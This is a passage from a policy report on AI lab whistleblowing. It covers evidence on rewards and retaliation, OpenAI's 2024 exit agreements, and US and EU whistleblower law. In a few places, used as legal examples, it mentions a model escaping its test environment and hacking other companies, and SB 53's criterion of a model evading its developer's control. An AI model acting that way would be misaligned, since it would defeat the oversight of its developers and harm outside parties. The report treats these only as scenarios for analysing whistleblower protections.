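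These shares probably understate what employees contributed. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the scandal, so they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal for Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. The researchers acknowledge that they would also credit the media if an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter.

The employees who spoke seem to have suffered for it. In 45 percent of the employee cases, they did not identify themselves. Where they did, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. That is higher than the retaliation rate among Beri and Baker's 30, although it rests on the employees' own allegations. Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, but their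 data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work.

External auditors resemble third-party AI evaluators in that both see inside a company that can decide not to have them back. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15 percent of auditors whose client was caught by someone else and 5 percent of auditors at large companies generally. There was also no significant evidence that whistleblowing won auditors new clients. Auditors exposed only about 16 of the 152 frauds studied, so "half" means roughly eight firms, but the gap is large. An evaluator who depends on a lab's invitation has a similar reason to avoid upsetting the lab.

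This evidence excludes frauds that nobody discovered or that companies stopped so early that no lawsuit followed. If employees are especially good at stopping problems early, their most useful work is missing from the data.

### Whether cash brings people forward

The strongest field evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from the same 152 cases. Successful claimants under the False Claims Act collect 15 to 30 percent of what the US government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry have a better chance of a reward than most. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries.

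The percentages are based on few cases, about seven of 17 health care frauds and 19 of 135 elsewhere. If someone else had exposed two of those seven first, the health care figure would have been 29 percent. The reward was also not assigned at random. Health care has many employees with professional duties to patients, which could make them readier to report fraud regardless of any reward. The result is still in the direction economic theory predicts, and the sums were large enough to matter to almost anyone. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average, though that figure excludes everyone who sued and lost.

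Rewards could also attract false accusations. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues reported that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without leading to more frivolous suits, and they saw this as a reason to extend rewards to corporate fraud in general. However, this finding may not apply to tips to a regulator, which cost almost nothing compared with bringing a suit.

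The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in 2010, shows what happens when anyone can send a tip. The table shows figures by fiscal year, ending on 30 September. It combines data from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* with Beri and Baker's more precise count of tips for 2024.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
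| 2024 | about 25,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people are reporting. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without theirs, the total rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, an increase that is not visible in the headline figures. Much of the burden of bad tips may also be easier to handle than it looks, since staff can recognise repeat messages from the same sender. The remaining 15,000 tips are harder to handle, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the office has only 30 to 50 staff to sift everything. AI may add to the load. Whistleblowers' lawyers say it is producing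 a surge of tips, according to Jarvis (2026) in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, although the SEC's total for 2026 was slightly lower than the year before.

Very few people get paid. The SEC made awards to 48 individuals in 2025 and 65 in 2026. Dividing 48 by the 27,000 tips doesn't give a success rate, because an award comes only after a completed case, usually years after the tip. The SEC also refused awards to 275 people in 2025. It refuses claimants whose information was accurate but not original, whose tip never reached the investigators, or who came forward only after officials had asked them about the matter, so a refusal doesn't show that the claimant lied. It barred five people from the programme, a penalty it can impose for three or more frivolous claims. No figure in the report shows how many tips were false.

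The awards averaged about $2.4 million in 2026, well below the $6.6 million that the engineer in the earlier example would need for money alone to persuade her. A few awards are very large, though, and she might receive one of them.

Award totals also depend on how many cases the SEC brings. Its enforcement actions have fallen by 56 percent since 2023, so fewer tips can lead to a reward. In one 2025 case, the whistleblower had helped the investigation considerably, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected no money by the time of its order. Smoak (2026), writing in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become less generous but accepts that it still supports the programme. An AI whistleblower office would have the same weakness, since employees could do everything right and still earn nothing if a new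 administration chose to bring fewer cases.

### What a busy hotline means

Most concerns never reach a regulator, so the best evidence about them comes from companies' own systems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. The data came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines and web-based reporting systems for other firms. The records included each report's contents, how closely managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how the case ended.

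A company with many internal reports might have a lot of misconduct, or it might have staff who trust the hotline. Stubben and Welch found that firms with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In a separate article, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

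NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* notes that some leadership teams want no reports at all, and that they can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the hotline exists. It also cites a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

But the researchers did not randomly assign hotlines to firms, and according to the NAVEX article, the firms with busier systems also tended to be older and more profitable. Good managers could produce both the reports and the clean legal record. If so, advertising the hotline at a badly run firm would achieve less than the correlation suggests. NAVEX also sells these systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

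Fewer fines could mean that internal reports lead managers to fix problems, but they could also mean that the reports help managers keep problems from the authorities. Buccirossi and colleagues' model, in which guilty managers buy an employee's silence, would produce the same pattern. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a count of fines alone. Fines would be even harder to interpret for an AI lab, because a lab can do something dangerous that no agency has the power to fine. To find out what happened, someone with access to both would have to compare the reports with what managers then did.

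### What experiments add

In field data, it is hard to separate the effect of a reward from the effects of the kinds of people and industries that receive it. In a laboratory, researchers can assign the reward at random and know who is lying. Three particularly relevant experiments together cover money, legal protection and public opinion.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo gave participants the role of employees who learn of law-breaking that profits their firm and harms the public. They varied whether a report earned a reward, whether members of the public could judge the whistleblower, and how much the public knew about the harm. Rewards substantially increased reporting. The experiment showed little sign of the effect that critics of rewards have long feared, in which people who would have reported out of duty stay quiet because payment makes them feel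 like mercenaries. A review by Niklas Wallmeier, cited by Beri and Baker, also finds that rewards increase reporting, but it finds the wider evidence on this effect conflicting.

The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when people understood the harm and discouraged it when they didn't. Anyone can see what is wrong with selling a drug that injures patients, but an engineer who reveals that an AI lab shortened a test for deceptive behaviour must first explain why the test matters. If the public is indifferent or dismisses her as a crank, the attention may make other engineers less willing to speak.

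Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested legal protection in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020). In their experiment, an employer may commit an offence, an employee may report one, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. The employer may also legitimately dismiss the employee for low productivity, so unproductive employees have a reason to make false reports that would protect their jobs. The researchers compared protection based on the employee's beliefs, which is easy to obtain, with protection based on facts.

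Easy protection led to more true reports but also more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less eager to investigate, which weakened the deterrent for employers. Stricter, fact-based protection reduced these problems. Easy protection can therefore leave honest whistleblowers worse off by making all whistleblowers less believable.

This result is awkward for AI, where there are good reasons to use a belief-based standard. An insider may have strong reason to think a model is dangerous long before anyone can prove it, and a rule that protects only people who turn out to be right would leave her unprotected when her warning is most useful. One compromise would be to require her to show what the lab did, but only to have a reasonable belief that it was dangerous. For example, she would have to show that the lab skipped a test, but not that skipping it would have caused a disaster.

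Schmolke and Utikal, in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and Situational Determinants* (2016), compared rewards with other legal incentives, including a fine for people who know of misconduct and fail to report it. Both rewards and fines made participants more likely to report. Fines would appeal to a government with little money, but they also make it an offense for a junior employee to stay silent out of fear. They may also discourage her from reporting late, because a late report would prove that she had known for some time.

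Participants in such experiments risk a modest payment, not a visa, equity worth ten years' salary, or their friends at work. The instructions also usually make it plain whether the conduct they saw was wrong. Experiments are therefore good evidence that an incentive pushes people in a certain direction, but poor evidence of how far it would push an engineer with millions at stake.

### From fraud to AI safety

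The best reason to apply these findings to AI labs is that employees see things in their ordinary work that outsiders would have to search for. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud. Insiders probably matter even more at a private AI company, because short sellers and stock analysts, who together caught more than a quarter of the 152 cases, concentrate on companies whose shares trade publicly. Industry regulators caught another 13 percent, but AI labs have not had an equivalent regulator with decades of experience and routine powers to inspect.

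Some of the older cases also look much like disputes over AI safety. Beri and Baker's 30 cases include that of David Lochridge, whom the submersible company OceanGate dismissed in 2018 after he questioned the safety of its experimental vessel, the Titan. OceanGate had decided against having an independent body certify the design and presented this as necessary for innovation. The Titan imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. Lochridge disagreed with his employer about how much testing a new technology needed, as a safety researcher at an AI lab might, and he had no falsified accounts to disclose.

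His case is also a reason for caution, because most of the data come from disputes in which the law was much clearer. Dyck and colleagues' 216 cases all began as lawsuits over alleged breaches of securities law, and the SEC's rewards also require a breach and a fine. If a lab broke a reporting rule and paid a $1 million fine, a 30 percent reward would be $300,000, less than a quarter of the engineer's expected loss of $1.32 million. If the lab broke no rule, she would get nothing. The evidence that rewards work therefore comes from areas where the law already forbids specific conduct and sets a large penalty for it.

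Timing also differs. In Beri and Baker's sample, wrongdoing that continued over time typically lasted about three years, so a slow investigation could still stop some of it. AI labs release new models every few months. By the time an office worked through its backlog to a tip about a skipped test, customers might have been using the model for a year and the lab might already have replaced it.

The findings on retaliation seem the safest to apply to AI labs. They come from different samples and methods, and they do not depend on whether the employer broke a law, since a manager can resent a complaint about legal conduct just as much. If anything, a report is easier to trace at a lab, because OpenAI and Anthropic have far fewer employees than the median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample, which had about 38,000.

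## What employees sign: confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

A company can discourage disclosures in advance by having staff promise silence in writing. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public facts. NDAs are common in the technology industry and often reasonable. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause caused a scandal in May 2024, mainly because the company threatened to take vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign it.

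### OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024

OpenAI's leverage over departing employees came from their equity. Business Insider reported that the company paid a base salary of $300,000 and granted about $500,000 a year in "profit participation units", a form of equity. A quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Staff at technology companies generally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already been paid.

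OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the holding company for employees' equity units, gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a "general release of claims". If they didn't, the company would reduce their units to zero, including the vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but this one had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so employees could not tell when they joined what else they might have to promise when they left.

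Departing staff learned of this from the exit letter and release OpenAI (2024) sent them. The letter repeated the 60-day condition, but the release lapsed after seven days. According to Vox, which obtained the documents, one employee asked for another week to review them and a second asked for two. The company told the first that it needed a signature within seven days, and it told the second that not signing "could impact your equity".

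The main terms of the 2024 release were these:

| Subject | What the employee agreed to | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | To give up all claims from before the signing date, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing claims | Claims that the law doesn't let people give up |
| Criticism | Not to make disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date | Legally protected rights; court and agency orders |
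| The agreement itself | To keep its terms secret "now and forever" | Lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| Company information | To keep it confidential at all times, including policies, staffing and "philosophies" | Written consent from the chief operating officer |
| Breach | To pay damages and legal fees and hand back the equity, if OpenAI proved its case | None |
| Disputes | To use private arbitration instead of a court | Injunctions; complaints to government agencies |

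In return, the employee kept the equity she had already earned. She could not criticize OpenAI or its officers, employees and investors, even if what she said was true. She was also liable if her husband told a friend about the terms. Because she had to keep the ban itself secret, outsiders could easily take her silence for satisfaction. The engineer in the earlier example had a 30 percent chance of losing her equity if she reported a danger. Under these terms, she could lose it for refusing to promise silence, even if she had disclosed nothing.

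One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units, Vox reported, but warned him in new papers that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Under the 2023 agreement, holders needed the company's consent to transfer units outside these company-run sales, and the company decided who could take part in each sale, how much they could sell and at what price. Someone could own $2 million of equity on paper and never be able to sell it, even if the company took none of it back.

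The agreement also let the company buy out a former employee at fair market value whenever it chose, which would end her share in any later growth. The company could cancel units outright, but only after removing the holder on one of several listed grounds, such as misconduct amounting to "Cause" or a good-faith finding that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. This power was somewhat narrower than Vox's description, which covered any employee the company dismissed. The "materially adverse" ground would still have worried a former employee who planned to criticise the company.

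### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mostly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, and that the equity he gave up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Press reports valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an advocacy group for AI insiders.

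He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he risked nearly $2 million for the right to criticise the company using information that was already public.

Piper (2024) revealed the exit terms in Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The company told her it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

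Kokotajlo's belief that he had given up his equity is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it had not cancelled anyone's. If he left in the month he announced his departure, his 60 days ran until at least the end of May, and OpenAI had changed its position by then.

On 22 May, after Vox published the documents, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. Quartz noted an exception for "mutual" clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI apologised for not changing the language sooner.

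The release emails did not all cover the same terms. One former employee reported that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and asked the HR department for permission before mentioning either in public. OpenAI told others that it didn't intend to enforce the agreement at all. Another person, by then at the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that the contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, which an email was not.

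These accounts appear under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post that estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements. It found only five who had publicly said they were released. Both numbers are uncertain, because some people first listed as possible signatories replied that they had never signed, and others may have been free to speak but chosen not to. The post asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so, which would make it easier to interpret the silence of the rest. This mattered because some of the former staff it listed had moved to government AI institutes and might have had to assess OpenAI's models.

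OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. When Vox asked whether the company would exclude people from them, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". But OpenAI had threatened to exclude people who didn't sign, wherever they worked.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May for the provision on cancelling equity. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

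Their signatures complicate these accounts. Kwon signed the exit letter, which states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Altman's signature appears three times at the end of the 2023 agreement. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. The documents prove that he approved the agreement, but the condition is on page 51 of a dense contract, and chief executives sign many such contracts on their lawyers' advice. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the clauses had caused but did not answer the question.

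In April 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, made a stronger accusation in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much Altman knew and how far he was involved, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the statement to a court under his own name. The conflict between his account and Altman's remains unresolved.

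### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees wrote to the chair of the SEC. They alleged that the company's NDAs discouraged staff from reporting securities violations, made them give up whistleblower awards, and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators (Nicodemus, Compliance Week, 2024).

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can count as impeding. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation, whether or not it silences anybody. The SEC can therefore act on the text of a contract without finding someone it deterred from speaking, which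 would be difficult because such people rarely come forward.

The 2024 release supports some of the allegations better than others. It expressly allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency, which counts against the claim that OpenAI prohibited such reports. But it made them waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. A later paragraph refers only to recovery from OpenAI, and since the SEC pays its own awards, lawyers could argue about whether the waiver covered those awards. The release required employees to notify the company of court or agency orders, but didn't require them to disclose conversations they started with regulators themselves. OpenAI used several versions of its agreements, so the complainants may have had others in mind.

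AIWI found no public reports that the SEC had acted on the complaint. This doesn't show that the complaint failed, since the SEC usually investigates in private. That July, five US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which it said it had long had. Under the policy, employees may report to agencies such as the SEC.

The SEC enforces the rule, though not often. Between 2011 and November 2024, it brought 32 actions over efforts to impede reporting, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It brought 11 in the 2024 fiscal year, more than in any earlier year. The largest penalty was $18 million, or about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's $80 billion valuation in May 2024. The rule also covers only securities violations.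 It would protect an insider who reports that a lab misled investors about a safety test, but probably not one who reports a danger that the lab had honestly described to investors.

### How an unenforceable agreement can still work

OpenAI might have had trouble enforcing its release in court. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI gave people only what they had already earned. The company could have answered that the 2023 agreement had always made the units conditional on a release. A court might also have refused to enforce the release on public policy grounds. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against legitimate whistleblowers.

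OpenAI's release may also have fallen short of California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022. GAO explains that under this law an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state that employees may disclose conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The release made an exception for sexual harassment and a general one for rights that people can't sign away, but it didn't include the required statement. Only a court could decide whether the general exception was enough. An employee with a week to decide whether to sign would probably not have been able to tell from it what she could say in public.

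Most of the six organisations that GAO interviewed said that sweeping or unclear NDAs deter people from reporting. Specialists said that courts will probably not enforce very broad agreements, but that employees may not know this and may stay silent for fear of a breach. Two of the specialists said that having to pay a lawyer to find out also deters people. This is expert opinion, and GAO did not survey employees or estimate how many reports are never made. Several of the six organisations, including Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project, exist to support whistleblowers.

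Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, gave GAO more direct evidence. They said that some people had refused to talk to them, or had told them less, because of an NDA. Others talked only after notifying the company under investigation, as some NDAs require, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC has said in a published memo that contract terms are unenforceable if they impede its investigations, but this can't reassure people who haven't heard of the memo.

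The former OpenAI employee at METR, who had signed the release, said the possible financial penalty had never affected their decisions. A reputation for keeping agreements mattered more, because labs share confidential information only with people they trust. This person thought that ordinary confidentiality held back more safety criticism than non-disparagement clauses did, since most of what an insider knows is confidential. Labs could also punish critics informally, for instance by collaborating with them less. One person's experience can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that the non-disparagement clauses OpenAI dropped, though more outrageous, mattered less than the confidentiality obligations it kept.

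### Protecting secrets without blocking warnings

Labs need confidentiality for legitimate reasons. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers a lab obtains by training it, because anyone with a copy can run the model. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights just by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. Confidentiality also protects users who have typed medical or legal problems into a chatbot.

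The US Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an insider who reports such a danger depends heavily on what her contract allows.

The US government's own NDAs offer a model. The NSA Office of the Inspector General cites a law that forbids spending public money to enforce such agreements unless they state that they do not override employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress and report wrongdoing to an inspector general. If the government can do this for classified information, a lab can presumably do it for trade secrets. A clause for a lab might read as follows:

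> The employee will keep confidential the company's model weights, unpublished research, security measures and user data, and any instructions that could help someone cause serious harm. No agreement with the company prevents the employee from reporting a concern to a government agency, a legislator, a lawyer, the company's board or an outside evaluator approved by the board. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, departed from a published safety commitment, or created a substantial and specific danger to the public. The report may include confidential information that the recipient needs to understand the concern. It may include model weights, user data or harmful instructions only if a government agency requests them and provides a secure way to send them. The employee does not have to notify the company or ask permission. Making a report will not affect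 the employee's equity, access to tender offers or right to a government award. The employee may criticise the company using information that is not confidential.

Suppose an engineer learns that her lab skipped a test it had publicly promised to run. Under this clause, she could send the state attorney general the internal messages that prove it, but not a copy of the model. After leaving, she could also write an article using the lab's published safety report to argue that the lab had released the model too early. The fourth paragraph removes the threat to her equity and the duty to notify that concerned the FTC.

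She could not send the same messages to a newspaper, even if the agency ignored her. Some supporters of whistleblowers would find that too strict, and their objection is reasonable if officials are slow or lack the expertise to understand the report. But a newspaper can't limit who reads what it prints. A compromise would let her say publicly that she had made a report and what it was about, without publishing the evidence. The clause also waives only the lab's own rights, so a customer whose secrets appeared in the messages might still have a claim against her.

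### What the labs' terms are now

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, which usually offer departing staff extra pay in return for promises. After public discussion of the terms in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said Anthropic would not enforce existing non-disparagement terms, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

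The table summarises what AIWI reports about the labs' terms. The scores come from the January 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, grades AI companies. The scores measure whether a company has publicly stated that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements don't block reports about safety.

| Company | Non-disparagement terms for leavers | Score for protecting safety reports |
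|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Removed from standard agreements; old ones not enforced | 10 out of 10 |
| OpenAI | Removed from standard exit papers; mutual ones remain | 7 out of 10 |
| Google | Not clear from public statements | 7 out of 10 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Not clear from public statements | 0 out of 10 |

A zero means that the company has disclosed no such protection, not that its contracts silence anyone. Even a ten doesn't show what an individual employee has signed. Agreements negotiated with senior staff, who know the most, may well differ from the standard form. OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, so the 2023 equity agreement may no longer describe what its staff hold.

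The labs have said less about equity than about criticism. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that taking back equity counts as retaliation. Anyone joining a private lab could ask to see the exit release before accepting the job, and ask whether a person who refuses to sign it can still sell shares in a tender offer.

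## What the law protects in the United States and the European Union

A private employer in the United States may dismiss someone for speaking up unless a specific law forbids it. The First Amendment doesn't prevent this because it restrains only the government. Congress has passed whistleblower laws one industry at a time, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts. Congress has not yet passed one for AI, so lab staff depend on state law and on statutes written for other purposes. The European Union has a general whistleblowing directive, which has applied to its AI Act since August 2026.

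These laws differ in who may report, what they may report, whom they may tell, what they must prove if their employer punishes them, and what they get if they win. The table covers the first two points.

| Law | Status | Who may report | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | Employees in California | Breaches of any law or regulation |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Risk staff at developers of the largest models | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 |
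| New York and Illinois whistleblower laws | In force | Employees in those states | Breaches of law; dangers to public health or safety |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts | In force | Mainly staff of listed companies; anyone who reports to the SEC | Securities fraud and related breaches |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | People whose work falls under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act |
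| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress | Paid staff and contractors | Federal breaches; security lapses; mishandled dangers |

These differences matter for an engineer who believes that a model could escape the closed environment in which her lab tests its hacking ability, even though the lab has broken no law. She could tell her manager, an attorney general, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who spotted the weakness before the Hugging Face incident and told a government body.

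### What she may report

Most lab staff would rely first on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for lab staff, quotes the main provision (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety testers, because their employers could otherwise argue that the testers had only been doing their work.

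Section 1102.5 covers only breaches of law, and a leaky test environment is not necessarily one. SB 53 has widened what counts as a breach. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, and a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. Kodama and Chen therefore conclude that section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports that her lab has departed from its published safety policy. An engineer whose lab skipped a test that its framework promised can now report a breach of law, which she could not have done in 2025. The engineer with the leaky test environment would need to check what her lab's framework promises about test environments before assuming that the lab has broken no law.

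SB 53 also protects reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but the danger has to be extreme. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the provision, which requires the danger to the public to be specific and substantial and to result from a "catastrophic risk". The definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

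- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that escapes and hacks other companies fits the list, but the threshold is harder to meet. If the engineer had foreseen only the Hugging Face break-in, she would probably have fallen short of it. She would need good reason to think that the same hole could lead to a far larger disaster. Other serious dangers aren't on the list. When SB 53 was a draft, LawAI gave the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks, and the final list also omits conventional explosives.

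New York and Illinois have a lower threshold for protection, with no minimum number of casualties. The Illinois law, as quoted by LawAI, protects any employee with a good-faith belief that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to public health and safety, according to Ganz and Koch. The engineer would probably qualify if she could name the fault in the test environment and the outside systems it exposed, but a general feeling that the lab was careless would not be specific enough.

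The federal securities laws would rarely apply to safety concerns at AI labs. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Dodd-Frank added rewards and stronger remedies for people who report to the SEC. A poorly isolated test environment isn't securities fraud, although it could become part of a fraud if the company had assured investors that its tests were isolated.

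In Europe, the directive protects reports of breaches, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. A "breach" under the directive includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating it, so the directive protects the engineer in reporting more kinds of conduct than section 1102.5 does. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If the lab was testing an unreleased model, a court might decide that the act didn't apply to the test.

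The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, may also help the engineer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about "systemic risks" from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to think it true. The promise applies even if no law has been broken. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026, but a promise in a code is weaker than a right she could enforce in court herself.

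### The danger test in the federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the US Senate in May 2025, with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. Its companion bill in the House is H.R.3460. The Act would protect people who report federal offences connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

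The bill's "substantial and specific danger" test comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, so courts have three decades of cases to guide them. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call on Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that the words would require an employee to establish both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. They also point out that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could cite any step it had taken, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the employee had no protection.

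The bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, so the engineer would need good reasons to think the response inadequate but wouldn't have to prove it. The complaint about proof is therefore somewhat overstated. The focus on inadequate responses is also sensible, because any lab that tests dangerous capabilities has dangers on its premises, and the public needs to hear about labs that handle them badly.

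But when the engineer first tells her manager about the leak, the lab has not yet had a chance to respond, so it can hardly have failed to respond. Read literally, the bill would protect her second warning better than her first. She might avoid this problem by reporting the leak as a security lapse, since the same flaw may also help a thief, and the bill's security provision doesn't mention the company's response. Deleting the disputed words would be simpler.

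### Whose reports count

SB 53's own protections cover few people, because a "covered employee" must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model's theft or escape that causes harm. A safety tester who reads an alarming message is covered, but a recruiter or chip engineer who reads it would have to rely on section 1102.5 and find a breach of law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill was changed to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections.

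The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any industry. It defines AI so broadly that it would apply to banks and hospitals that use AI as well as to labs. Its main gap is that it leaves out unpaid outside testers, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work. Gitau and colleagues explain that evaluation organisations often test models under an unpaid partnership, so their researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the lab they might want to report. If such a researcher told a regulator that a lab had published only its favourable results, the bill would not stop the lab from retaliating against her.

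Early cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act show why it matters whom a whistleblower law covers. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would include most third-party evaluators, but probably not academics who probe public models on their own initiative. Sayidali and colleagues note that labs can also suspend these researchers' accounts.

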